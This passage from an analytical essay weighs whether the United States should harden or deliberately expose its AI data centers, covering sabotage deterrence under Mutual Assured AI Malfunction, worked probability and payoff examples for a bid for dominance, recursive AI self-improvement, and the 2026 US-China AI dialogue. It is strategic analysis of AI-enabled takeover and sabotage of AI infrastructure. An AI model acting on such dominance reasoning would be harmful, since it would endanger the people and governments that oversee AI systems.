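This is the worst option for a leader that wants others to believe its promises. China could no longer stop a bid, would not dare to try, and could not tell whether one was under way. Even if the United States were keeping its promise, secrecy would hide the evidence that could reassure China, because a hidden commercial project and a hidden bid look alike from outside.

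But Wildeford and Delaney mention the strategy partly because it keeps a decisive American victory possible. They note that the United States may not want to give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. An American government that chose the strategy for this reason could not honestly promise its rivals that it would not seek the victory they fear.

### Whether protection would cause panic

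Hendrycks and Khoja reply that "an opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence" would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. They don't think protecting AI infrastructure would remove the reasons for conflict, because countries would still fear being dominated. They also doubt that wary rivals would accept voluntary halts to AI development without a way to detect and stop violations.

Mazarr and his two RAND colleagues reverse the accusation, warning that threats of sabotage could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each country would watch the other with near paranoia.

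Mazarr's pledge not to attack is easier to enforce than a halt to development. If the leader's data centers are well protected, a rival gains little by attacking them, so its promise not to attack is more believable. Leaving them exposed makes the leader's promise not to dominate more believable. A leader can't get the full benefit of both protection and exposure from the same data center.

The blog review of Rideout raises an objection similar to Hendrycks and Khoja's, that Beijing could see American hardening of data centers as preparation for a breakout. How strongly hardening suggests such a plan depends on how many peaceful governments would also harden their data centers.

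Suppose China initially sees a 40 percent chance that the United States would seize dominance if it could, and that 90 percent of governments with such ambitions would harden their sites. If only 10 percent of peaceful governments would do the same, seeing the United States harden its sites should raise China's estimate to about 86 percent. If 60 percent of peaceful governments would, the estimate should rise only to 50 percent. In the earlier example, China attacks hardened sites when it thinks a bid for dominance is more than 67 percent likely, so it would attack only in the first case.

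The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers have probably moved the world toward the second case, because every government now has an ordinary reason to protect such buildings. That is a more plausible reason for installing jammers against drones than for burying sites against hypersonic missiles. The sites also remain exposed until the work is finished, and during that time China would attack them at a suspicion of only 25 percent, which is lower than both 50 and 86 percent.

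A country that intends to protect its AI infrastructure should do it early, when its lead is small and few people in the rival government expect a sudden shift in power. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that the country would then enter the most dangerous period with its sites already protected. They would be right if recursive AI self-improvement later gave the country a decisive lead.

### How sudden a decisive lead would be

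The disagreement is about how large an advantage AI could bring before others had time to respond. The example below varies the value of dominance and keeps the earlier numbers. The leader loses 50 if its bid fails, and sabotage works 80 percent of the time against exposed sites and 30 percent against protected ones.

| Value of a successful bid | Expected value of a bid from exposed sites | Expected value of a bid from protected sites | What the leader does |
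|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −36 | −1 | Makes no bid either way |
| 100 | −20 | +55 | Makes a bid only if protected |
| 1,000 | +160 | +685 | Makes a bid either way |

If AI brings only modest advantages at any one time, as Mazarr expects, the leader has nothing to gain from a bid for dominance, and leaving the sites exposed only makes them easier for others to attack. If the first country to reach superintelligence would control the world, exposure doesn't deter the leader, although it gives the rival a better chance of stopping the attempt. Exposure makes the leader's promise credible only when dominance is worth between about 21 and 200. Different numbers would move these limits, but a middle range would exist whenever exposure makes sabotage more likely to work.

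Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most frontier AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has considered what would happen if AI did a decade of research in a year or a month. Both know the technology well, but they also benefit when investors believe them.

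Anthropic's figures for its own research are more informative. Its Claude models led 26 percent of that research in August. If that share kept rising at the same pace as it had since February, it would reach 90 percent near the end of 2027. If it followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it would pass 90 percent around February 2027.

Both projections rest on two data points that the company's own models helped produce, so neither deserves much weight. But they show that the question could become urgent within about a year, before anyone could bury a large data center.

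Even very fast research doesn't by itself give a country power over others. Someone still has to turn the results into weapons or other products, build them in large numbers and get them to work. This is the stronger part of Mazarr's argument, and Anthropic's figures aren't relevant to it. The evidence from 2026 makes a sudden acceleration of AI research more plausible, but it has much less bearing on the likelihood of a sudden military advantage.

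Uneven progress in AI is also less reassuring than Mazarr suggests. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, doubts that AGI will arrive like a messiah and transform everything. He calls AI "spiky" because it advances quickly in some areas and slowly in others, and he thinks it is already transforming the ability to attack and defend software. A sudden American lead in finding submarines or disabling command systems might be enough to alarm a rival, even if American AI were still mediocre at biology.

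Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as the evidence. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expected a sudden advantage from AI might try to undermine a rival's program, even if they were wrong. Predd and colleagues found some support for this in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, where participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive American response. Protecting data centers would make an attack on them less likely to succeed, but it would not change what leaders believed.

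### What governments are doing

So far, governments have protected or dispersed data centers mostly for reasons unrelated to this debate, such as the United Arab Emirates' fear of Iran and China's search for cheaper electricity.

The two leading countries have begun to talk about AI. On September 25, 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this announcement and the nearly identical Chinese one, which the State Council published the next day and which calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

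The American name for the dialogue is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term, though the Chinese statement doesn't use it. The name therefore doesn't show that either government is preparing for AI that is far better than humans at nearly everything.

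Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a November speech. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also expected them to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi for the third time that year, and that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

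These topics are closest to Mazarr's proposals for reassurance and better information. They include neither a pledge to leave each other's data centers alone nor a limit on protecting them. Researchers and technology executives, rather than officials, have proposed keeping data centers exposed or banning bunkers.

The incident channel could help under either policy. If an American training run failed and the company suspected sabotage, Washington could ask Beijing about it before retaliating. A denial wouldn't prove anything, but investigators could look for an ordinary fault while the two governments talked.

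American writers disagree about how Chinese experts see the competition. Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. He says they think of AI as a gradual contest in which applying the technology widely matters as much as having the best model, and that they expect China's openly released models, though less powerful, to win it influence abroad in the long run. Hendrycks and Khoja think Americans should assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the dangers as American analysts are. Neither essay quotes a Chinese response to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction itself.

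If Mazarr's description is right, leaving American data centers exposed would do little to reassure China at present, because China isn't afraid of what exposure is supposed to prevent. Protecting them would cause little alarm for the same reason. Both the reassurance and the alarm would grow if a breakthrough changed Chinese opinion, and Chinese leaders might then reconsider what the United States had built before they became worried.

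### Protecting some sites and exposing others

Wildeford and Delaney list deliberate vulnerability among the steps that could support a standoff. A government could limit that vulnerability to frontier training campuses that serve no other users, and protect the data centers that serve the economy. Attacks like Iran's would then do less damage to banks and hospitals.

However, a bid for dominance might not need the exposed sites. Running thousands of copies of an AI researcher is closer to running a chatbot than to training a model, so a protected commercial data center could do it. Training their successors would still take a large cluster of closely connected chips, but the developer might move that work to a protected site too.

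An agreement would therefore have to limit protected computing capacity. Suppose a bid takes 50 units of computing power and the leader has 100. If 60 of those are in protected sites, the leader could lose every exposed site and still have enough for a bid, but if only 40 are protected, it would fall short. If better algorithms halve the amount needed each year, 25 units will be enough a year later, so the limit would have to fall below 25. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty could keep its limit of 100 interceptors for decades because interceptors improved more slowly.

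Inspectors could also check the connections between chips at protected sites. Small groups of linked chips are enough to answer individual users' questions. A rule that kept the groups small would make the sites poorly suited to training a frontier model, but they could still run copies of an existing one.

A leader could also prepare protection without building it. It might worry that its rival will attack without cause, and want to be able to harden its sites if relations get worse. In the earlier example of a buried site, the rival needed 24 months to notice the work and respond. If the leader used planning and surveys to cut the building time from 72 months to 36, it would gain some insurance and still leave the rival a year to spare. If it had already dug the tunnels, the rival would have far less time.

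Mazarr proposes that the two countries make a general commitment not to attack each other's AI programs. This pledge could also be part of a policy of exposure, but its terms would have to change, because exposure would no longer restrain a leader that fully believed its rival's pledge. The rival would have to promise to spare the exposed sites unless the leader made a bid, a promise that Hendrycks and colleagues left out of their understanding on fortifications. But the two governments would need to agree on what counts as a bid, and the gradual automation of AI research is making that harder.

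Timing also matters. China would have little reason to object if the United States protected its commercial sites while China still saw AI as a gradual contest, and announced a limit on their capacity at the same time. Building the same protections after a breakthrough would look like preparation for a bid for dominance.
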